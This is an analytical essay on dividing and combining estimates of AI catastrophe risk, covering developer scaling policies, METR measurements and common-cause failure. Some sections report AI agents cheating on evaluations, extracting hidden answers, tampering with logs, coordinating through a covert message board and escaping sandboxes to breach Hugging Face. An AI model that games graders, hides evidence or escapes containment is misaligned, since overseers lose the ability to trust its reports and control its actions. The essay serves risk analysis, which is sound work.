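Both ways of dividing the problem work best when an identifiable event causes the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this a decisive catastrophe. In her main example, a superintelligent system suddenly does irreversible damage in pursuit of its goal. She argues that researchers have neglected accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

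She calls her method systems analysis, but takes it from the work of Ludwig von Bertalanffy, Jay Forrester and Donella Meadows, not from RAND. She uses it to trace how a disturbance spreads through connected parts of a system, how feedback amplifies it, and how the system can change abruptly at a threshold.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated images and personalized propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on facts, and mass surveillance has weakened their trust in government. Household devices have given criminals new ways to attack power grids and communications. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and distrust prevents governments from working together to restore order. Regional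 conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

No system in this scenario has to seek power, so the scenario falls outside Carlsmith's six premises, which he did not intend to cover such cases. The scenario would also be hard to divide into any single list of stages. Job losses might make propaganda more effective, or propaganda might prevent a government from helping the unemployed. The chain rule would be exact for either sequence, but the analyst would have to estimate many sequences and avoid counting the same future twice.

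A list of hazards has a different weakness, which is that it can miss catastrophes caused by several hazards together. Suppose there are five kinds of disruption, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of occurring in a given decade. Society can recover from any two, but collapses if three or more occur in the same decade. The chance of collapse is 5.8 per cent. Yet if five teams each studied one disruption, each could correctly report that its disruption would never cause a collapse by itself, and adding their results would give a total risk of zero.

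If the team working on propaganda halves its hazard to 10 per cent, the chance of collapse falls from 5.8 to 4.3 per cent. But if the team judges its work by whether propaganda alone could end civilization, it will conclude that it has achieved nothing. McKean warned about this kind of spillover.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her claim that a local problem can become a global one, but it does not show that the damage would be permanent, since the world's economies recovered from the pandemic. Connections can also allow other regions to send food, money and engineers to a damaged one.

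Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real and that a simpler model would overlook it. She proposes monitoring for early signs of instability and testing the idea with simulations. Until someone does this, her scenario shows how an accumulative catastrophe might happen but little about how likely it is. It is still a good reason not to conclude that the total risk is zero because every team found zero risk in its own part.

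Hendrycks and colleagues also recognize that smaller harms can contribute to a catastrophe. They argue that disinformation, cyberattacks and concentrated power already do damage, and that AI could make each much worse. They therefore want broad measures, such as safety regulation and legal liability, as well as research on controlling AI. They and Kasirzadeh differ mainly in emphasis, but a reader who used only their four categories as a checklist could miss how the harms combine.

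### Using more than one division

An analyst can divide AI catastrophe into hazards and then divide each hazard into stages. Carlsmith's six premises divide one hazard into stages, the hazard that Hendrycks and colleagues call rogue AIs and Bengio and colleagues call loss of control. An analyst could also divide bioterrorism into stages, such as obtaining a capable model, making a pathogen and releasing it, and then combine the results for the different hazards.

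The analyst can look for gaps by taking a few specific stories and trying to place each of them in both divisions.

| Story | Carlsmith's stages | Categories of Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A deployed system seeks power and permanently takes control | Fits all six | Rogue AIs, and perhaps the AI race |
| A company in a race leaks a model, and a terrorist uses it to cause a pandemic | Does not fit | Malicious use, organizational risks and the AI race |
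| Propaganda, job losses and a cyberattack together cause a collapse | Does not fit | Parts fit under malicious use and the AI race, but no category covers the whole |

A scenario that fits none of the parts needs its own estimate, and only one team should count a scenario that fits several. That team has to know what the others are assuming. Kasirzadeh proposes something similar for governments, in which separate bodies would monitor different sectors and share their data while a central authority oversaw the most advanced AI. For accumulative catastrophe, someone would also have to study the shared data for combinations that no single body would see.

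## Choosing what to measure in each part of AI risk

AI developers already divide the risk from a new model among teams, and each team judges its part by a proxy it can measure before release. Anthropic does this under its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI under its Preparedness Framework. Both companies name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, and strengthen their safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. They publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies each new model.

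### Four risks and their tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The table lists four risks, how one of the two companies judged each, and what else would have to happen before the thing the company measured led to a catastrophe.

| Risk | What the developer measures | Harm it stands for | What lies between them |
|---|---|---|---|
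| Biological and chemical weapons (Anthropic) | Whether the model can replace scarce experts in making a novel weapon | Mass deaths from such a weapon | Someone has to want the weapon, get past the safeguards, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result |
| Cyberattacks (OpenAI) | Whether the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Lasting damage to power, banking or other services | An attacker has to gain access to the full capability, and defenders have to fail to repair the flaws and restore the services |
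| AI research (Anthropic) | Whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's own progress | AI systems that people can no longer control | The acceleration has to last, safety research has to fall behind, and the new systems have to be dangerous |
| Misalignment (Anthropic) | How the model behaves in thousands of simulated scenarios | Catastrophic harm from a model with aims its developer did not intend | The model has to behave worse in real use than in tests, be able to do great harm, and escape monitoring |

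For weapons, Anthropic distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which concern known kinds of biological and chemical weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having the first but not the second. Its testers found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce experts.

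Anthropic used to apply a broader test. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the company once asked whether a model could significantly help people who were trying to make novel weapons. A group with its own virologist might need six years to make one. If a model cut that to three years without replacing the virologist, the new test would miss the harm. Mowshowitz regards the change as a weakening of the policy. But the new test is probably easier to apply, because "significantly help" is vague (a good textbook also helps) and testers may find it easier to agree on whether a model can do an expert's job.

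Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the company's top cyber threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems with the right tools and access. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it scored 100 per cent on one test of this kind, ExploitBench, and 42.4 per cent on another, ExploitGym. Testers cannot use ExploitBench to tell whether the next model is better, because no model can score more than 100 per cent.

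A capability score also leaves out who can use the capability. On 1 September Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it describes in their *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The underlying model has the same abilities in both forms, but the risk to the public depends on how well the safeguards work and on who gets Mythos 5.1.

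### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research

Anthropic's test for AI research looks more exact than the others because it contains a number. In September the company reported that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of its pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had tested Opus 5.5 for ten business days to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

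METR published a deeper study on 5 November, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

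If AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than double. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of the interval and 2.4 at the top. It is therefore unclear from METR's figures whether Anthropic has passed the threshold, and someone would still have to decide how long an acceleration must last to be "sustained". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and the policy and thought that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz, who quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised.

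The answer also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in its system card for another model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The index behind both figures combines scores on tasks that are easy to check, so METR warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much larger estimate, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast. For example, if writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes that half 12 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

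Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers go faster, and he promised a report on where Anthropic stood under its own policy. His reason is plausible, but the removals leave Anthropic as the main judge of whether it has passed its own test.

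### Good behaviour in tests

Anthropic's most comprehensive test for misalignment is an automated audit that puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model so far, but acknowledges that the testing has limits. The system card also reports that when Anthropic tested the model as an agent, without the safeguards it uses in practice, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. An analyst could therefore rank Opus 5.5 first or last, depending on which of the two tests they chose.

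Anthropic based its overall judgement on more than the audit score. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on a series of claims: that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that harm from known misalignment should be low, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the remaining risk. The report also lists ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. This kind of argument explains much more of the connection between the measure and the harm, but another team cannot rerun it as it could rerun an audit.

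Assessed risk can also rise while audit scores improve. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from the company's most capable general-access model as very low. By September, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, even though Opus 5.5 had done better in the audit than any earlier model. Both assessments can be right because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

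### One model and three time horizons

METR often summarizes what a model can do by its 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A long horizon matters for AI research because most research projects take people days or months.

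In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR defined cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules.

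| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that under the first rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and behind Claude Mythos. Under the third rule, Sol would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6.

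These differences come from the choice of what to measure, not from measurement error. A measurement error is a gap between a reading and the true value of something already defined, and testers can usually reduce it by taking more readings. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two, and the testers know exactly what happened each time. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent if the testers discard the four attempts in which it cheated. Repeating the test a thousand times with the same pattern of results would not change these rates, so the testers have to decide what they want to know.

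Someone who wants to use the model for research should count cheating as failure, because a faked result is worthless. Someone who fears that a model will break out of its restrictions has reason to count it as success, because finding a way round the rules is the ability they fear. Discarding the attempts limits the measurement to tasks on which the model did not happen to cheat. In Sol's case, it also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

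Under METR's standard rule, the more a model cheats, the shorter its horizon becomes. If the result goes only to a team that measures capability, bad behaviour therefore makes the model look less dangerous. METR avoided this problem by treating the cheating as evidence about misalignment as well. Sol had also concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI had reported that the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence.

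METR's result also had ordinary measurement error. It depended on how well METR detected cheating, and there were too few long tasks to produce narrow intervals. Better detection and more long tasks would improve each of the three estimates but would not show which one to use.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Other test scores and the long-term trend led it to believe that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research. That judgement is reasonable, but it relies on scores that OpenAI supplied, and METR could not determine whether Sol met the threshold from a horizon measurement alone.

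METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. If later models showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. By this reasoning, a record score like Opus 5.5's could mean either that the model behaves better or that it has learned to evade detection. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations without other evidence about how the model behaves when it does not expect a test.

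### What separate tests are good for

Developers have good reasons to keep separate tests despite these faults, because each test measures a specific ability and its result can lead to a specific action. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By the release four weeks later, the company had tightened isolation, encrypted saved copies of the model, and begun monitoring the tools the model used, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also planned to limit its most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers at first, then extend access for defensive work.

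OpenAI's engineers could not have worked out what to lock from a single estimate that AI as a whole had become somewhat more dangerous. Anthropic's tests also led to specific measures. The company gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Because of the model's cyber abilities, Anthropic also accepted a wider safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests it blocked by mistake.

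A test that people can repeat also lets them compare models. When OpenAI changed some of its alignment tests in September, it ran Astra on the new versions and added the results to the model's system card (OpenAI 2026, list of changes). Without those results, nobody could have told whether a later model scored differently from Astra because the model was different or because the test was.

But tests become less informative as models improve. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that models now get top marks on Anthropic's tests of autonomy, and that the company is relying on impressions instead. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar change in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since February 2026 Anthropic has put less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This lets Anthropic consider evidence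 that a threshold leaves out, but it loses some of the advantages of a test that anyone can repeat and that forces the company to act.

### Added risk and total risk

Even a perfect measure of risk needs a baseline. A developer can measure the total risk after a release, or only the risk that the release adds to what already exists.

Five developers might each promise not to release a model that adds more than one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. If each releases a model that adds exactly one point, all five keep their promise and the total rises by five points. If the public would accept an increase of only three, the fourth release exceeds that limit, even though its developer did the same as the first three. A second round of such releases would bring the increase to ten points. Each developer takes its rivals' conduct as given, including the models they have already released.

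Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has a marginal risk provision that lets OpenAI adjust its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

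These conditions rule out a simple race to the bottom, but they do not cap the total risk. Five companies could each make an adjustment too small to increase the overall risk meaningfully, but the five adjustments together could still do so. If every other company only has to be more careful than the most careless one, that company influences the standard for all of them.

Anthropic takes a different approach in version 3 of its policy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company says it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months that is candid about the full risk, including when a model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little to the danger from rivals' models. The reports could therefore show readers the total risk, which a comparison with rivals hides. They do not limit that risk, and Mowshowitz reads the policy as a plan that Anthropic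 can change at any time, not a set of commitments.

The policy also lists what Anthropic will do by itself and, separately, what it would like every developer to be required to do. Mowshowitz argues that if the second list is what safety requires, doing less must be unsafe. That is probably true of the industry as a whole, but it doesn't follow that each item would help if only one company adopted it. For example, a company that protects its own models from theft reduces risk whatever others do, but it may achieve very little by withholding an ability that four rivals already sell.

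A developer can make a similar mistake by comparing each new model with its previous one. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded overall that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Opus 5 in July. This saves work and is sound for one release, as long as the earlier judgement was right. But if each model could be 5 per cent more capable than the last and still count as similar, the tenth could be 63 per cent more capable than the model Anthropic originally assessed. A developer can avoid this by comparing every new model with a fixed standard, as Anthropic partly did when it checked Opus 5.5 for the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

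### Acting alone

Developers compare themselves with rivals partly to excuse a release, but also to argue that the world might not be safer if only one company stopped. Whether they are right depends on how the risks from different companies are related, as these invented figures show.

| How the five developers' risks are related | Total if all release | Total if one holds back | Total if all hold back |
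|---|---|---|---|
| Each model adds a separate risk | 5 points | 4 points | 0 |
| All five offer the same dangerous ability | 5 points | 5 points | 0 |
| The one that holds back was the most careful, and its customers move to riskier rivals | 5 points | 5.5 points | 0 |

In the second row, every developer can truthfully claim that its model adds no risk, since the total would be the same without it. The five added risks sum to zero, while the total is five points. A developer that looks only at its own contribution will never find a reason to stop, although the five could remove the whole risk by stopping together.

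Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes an argument similar to the one in the third row. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he helped found the company because he thought its existence could lower the overall risk from AI. It would publish safety methods that others could adopt, and its good practices would attract staff whom rivals also wanted. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He also admits that a leading company has the most influence of this kind but accelerates the whole field by being ahead.

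Amodei has chosen the right criterion, which compares total risk with Anthropic to total risk without it, but nobody can observe the second total. Suppose four rivals would pose a risk of 2 points each without Anthropic, or 8 in all. If Anthropic's example lowers each rival's risk to 1.5 and its own models add 1 point, the total falls to 7. If competition from Anthropic also makes the rivals hurry, which adds half a point per rival, the total rises to 9. A small change in one unmeasured effect therefore determines whether Anthropic raises or lowers total risk.

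Anthropic also has an interest in one answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Neither point proves Amodei wrong about the total, but both are reasons for someone outside the company to make the estimate.

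### The case for coordination

Even if one company cannot reduce the total much by stopping, the companies together can. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares them to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to protect itself. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, went further and called for a coordinated slowdown.

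In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind over the previous few months. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about how an advanced system could go wrong. Current models are strong enough to do so, and he believed an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk.

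His plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that others could verify its promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support to do this because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

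In November Amodei still thought that halting development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that Anthropic had argued in June that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could prove they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the company was genuinely calling for a slowdown. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as before gives his doubt some support, although one would also expect this of a company that follows Amodei's argument and slows down only when its rivals do.

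In his November essay, Amodei proposed that legislation include a speed limit to prevent AI systems from completely taking over their own improvement. Legislators would have to choose how to measure speed, and they would face the same difficulties METR did inside Anthropic. METR's best estimate of the company's acceleration was between 1.5 and 2.8 times, so a legal limit of 2 would have fallen near the middle of that range. The estimate also rose when METR counted unreleased models. A company that could decide which models to count, or which tasks to put in the index, could partly control whether it complied with the law.

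## Combining the parts into a judgement of the whole

Someone deciding whether to release a model, or even whether to test it, may have to form one judgement from separate reports on what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Multiplying the separate failure rates gives the right answer only if the parts fail independently, and teams that each study one part seldom know whether this is true.

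### Failures with a common cause

Engineers protect dangerous equipment with several safeguards, so that if one fails another may still work. If three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Nuclear regulators learned that they could not rely on this. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, by the research group SaferAI, they once treated the consequences of even the worst reactor accident as effectively zero, because they expected physical barriers to contain the radioactive material. In 1966 experts recognized that a core meltdown in a large reactor could itself breach those barriers.

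Engineers who assess nuclear plants can allow for such links with the beta-factor method. Beta (β) is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause that disables all of them. Suppose a group of power plants has recorded 200 failures of individual backup generators, and 20 of these occurred when contaminated fuel stopped every generator at a plant. Beta is then 20/200, or 10 per cent. If each safeguard fails with probability Q, the chance that all n of them fail together is approximately

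P ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of the common cause, and the second is the chance that all the safeguards fail at the same time for separate reasons. For three safeguards with Q and β both at 10 per cent, the result is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1 per cent, which is almost eleven times the figure for independent safeguards.

| Change to the three safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a common cause |
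|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| Add a fourth of the same kind | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| Halve how often each one fails | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| Halve the share of failures from the common cause | 0.1% | 0.59% |

The fourth safeguard removes about 6 per cent of the risk here, whereas it would remove 90 per cent if it were independent. A plant might do better to replace one of its three generators with a battery that fails 20 per cent of the time but needs no fuel. The two remaining generators would fail together about 1.8 per cent of the time, and the battery would also fail in a fifth of those cases, so the plant would lose all power 0.36 per cent of the time. An engineer who judged each device by its own failure rate would reject the battery.

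The method's accuracy depends on the estimate of beta, which an analyst mostly has to guess because nobody has long records of failures for AI safeguards. The three safeguards would fail together 0.2 per cent of the time if beta were 1 per cent, and 3 per cent of the time if it were 30 per cent. The formula also assumes that the common cause disables every safeguard, although a real one might disable only two. It treats failures as chance events, but an opponent who sees the defences first will look for a weakness they share.

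An analyst can estimate beta by testing all three safeguards on the same cases, but not by testing each one separately. In 1,000 trial attacks, about one would get past all three safeguards if they were independent, and about 11 would if beta were 10 per cent.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents, working through tasks by themselves in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to isolate them. OpenAI left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out of the sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

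The containment failed when agents combined several unknown flaws in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes. They also used the service to leave each other messages, though they were supposed to work separately. The agents also misbehaved by searching for the answers instead of solving the tasks, and some continued after noting that they were probably exceeding their instructions. The test failed as a measurement because OpenAI's grader checked whether an agent's answer was right but not how the agent got it, so cheating could count as skill.

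Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In his summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheating and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says these efforts gained them nothing, because the agents had read a public version of the grader and wrongly assumed that the company's version would also check their method.

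These failures were connected. ExploitGym measures skill at breaking software, and software confined the agents, so a model that does well on the test is more likely to escape from it. The difficulty of the tasks also affected how the agents behaved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible, and those that reasoned for longest sometimes took greater risks.

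An earlier failure of containment may also have affected the agents' conduct. OpenAI says in its technical report that the model behind the agents that set up the July message board was trained while agents already had an earlier board and unintended internet access. Cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to this model, and the training sometimes rewarded it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to behave the same way in July, but has not shown how much difference it made.

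OpenAI tested the models without several of the usual layers of protection. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The company also had programs that monitor a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in July might have caught less, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the investigation to improve them.

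The company could not assess the agents one at a time because they shared a message board. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used it. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out by itself, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that at least one would find it. On average, one or two would escape if the agents could not communicate, but with a message board the first to escape could tell all the others.

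Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. These agents would raise the model's average score for good conduct. But if 90 per cent of 1,200 agents refuse, the remaining 120 can still use what any one of them discovers. This risk therefore depends much more on the worst-behaved agents than on the average.

Different people at OpenAI also had different pieces of the evidence. One team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The service broke down on 4 July. The leaders who handled the breakdown did not know about the message board or did not see what it meant. They had the known flaws repaired, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI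 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to explain the failure and to limit the damage to its reputation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Neither period includes May, when the agents first left messages and one team first noticed, so the outside report is better evidence about how the agents behaved than about how the company responded to the early signs.

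OpenAI concluded that agents can combine flaws into attacks that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". It recommends several independent controls for each purpose. That is good advice, but the decisions people make about each control also have to be independent. Even if a sandbox, a monitor and a set of instructions share no software, one manager can switch off two of them for the same test.

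### Steps for combining findings

A reviewer who has separate findings about a system can combine them as follows.

1. Write down what each finding relies on, including equipment, staff, data and assumptions. Anything that appears under two findings is a possible common cause. In OpenAI's case, the software service would have appeared under isolation from the internet and under isolation from other agents.
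2. Trace the spillovers by asking how a change in each part would affect the others. Include improvements, since a more capable model can make the same sandbox less secure.
3. Estimate the parts again together. Take each common cause in turn, and ask how likely each part is to fail when the cause is present and when it is absent.
4. Compare the result with a direct estimate of the whole, from past cases or from people who have not seen the calculation.
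5. Change each estimate and each link in turn, and report which ones change the answer most.

Suppose three teams study a programme of tests like OpenAI's. One finds that agents try to escape in 10 per cent of tests, another that containment would fail in 10 per cent, and the third that monitoring would miss an escape in 10 per cent. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.1 per cent chance of an unnoticed escape. But a reviewer learns that a fifth of the tests contain tasks that look impossible, and asks the teams for separate figures for those tests and the rest.

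| Kind of test | Share of tests | Agents try to get out | Containment would fail | Monitoring would miss it | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 2.5% | 5% | 5% | 0.006% |
| Seemingly impossible | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 3.6% |
| All tests | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.73% |

The combined risk is seven times as high, although no team's average has changed. A hidden factor that affects every stage of a catastrophe raises the combined risk for the same reason. In a programme of 100 tests, the chance of at least one unnoticed escape is about 52 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the first calculation.

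To estimate the escape rate directly, the reviewer looks at 300 earlier tests of the same kind and finds six escapes that nobody noticed at the time. At the calculated rate of 0.73 per cent there should have been about two, and six or more would occur by chance only about once in 40 such series. The calculation probably still leaves out a link between the parts, perhaps that agents in different tests were sharing what they found.

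The seemingly impossible tests account for about 99 per cent of the calculated risk. Halving the monitoring failures in those tests would lower the total from 0.73 to 0.37 per cent, while halving all three rates in the ordinary tests would hardly change the total. A reviewer who reports only the total leaves out the most useful result, which is where to put the better monitors.

### Drawing the connections

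Analysts' several methods for carrying out these steps differ mainly in how much of the dependence between the parts they preserve. An influence diagram can preserve the most. An arrow between two factors in the diagram means that learning about one would change the probability of the other. Contaminated fuel would have an arrow to each generator, so the calculated probability of the generators failing together would be higher than if their failures were treated as independent.

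*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees to show how events could combine into a catastrophe, and influence diagrams to show how measures might make those events less likely. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), a larger effort, maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk. It connects the routes to advanced AI, the speed of progress, the effects of safety research and the ways people could lose control. It also describes a first software version that can take probabilities as inputs.

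The project has been more useful for finding disagreements than for estimating the total. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes how its members planned to question experts. They began by asking people to sort cards with terms from the field into groups, because two experts who give different probabilities may just mean different things by the same word. At that point they had tried the method only among themselves. They also planned to include doubts about the whole model, such as whether anyone can forecast so far ahead, since a problem of that kind could cause errors in every estimate at once.

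Each arrow also adds work. If a factor depends on three others that can each be true or false, an expert has to give eight probabilities, and if it depends on ten, 1,024. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to reduce this work with a program that extracts such models from written arguments. The project's diagrams have no loops, so if two factors make each other worse, as job losses and propaganda might in Kasirzadeh's scenario, the analyst has to draw both again for each period.

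### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants and spacecraft. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a workbook for AI systems. Assessors go through a system's abilities, knowledge and surroundings, write scenarios of how each could lead to harm, and estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. They rate severity and likelihood in broad bands rather than exact figures.

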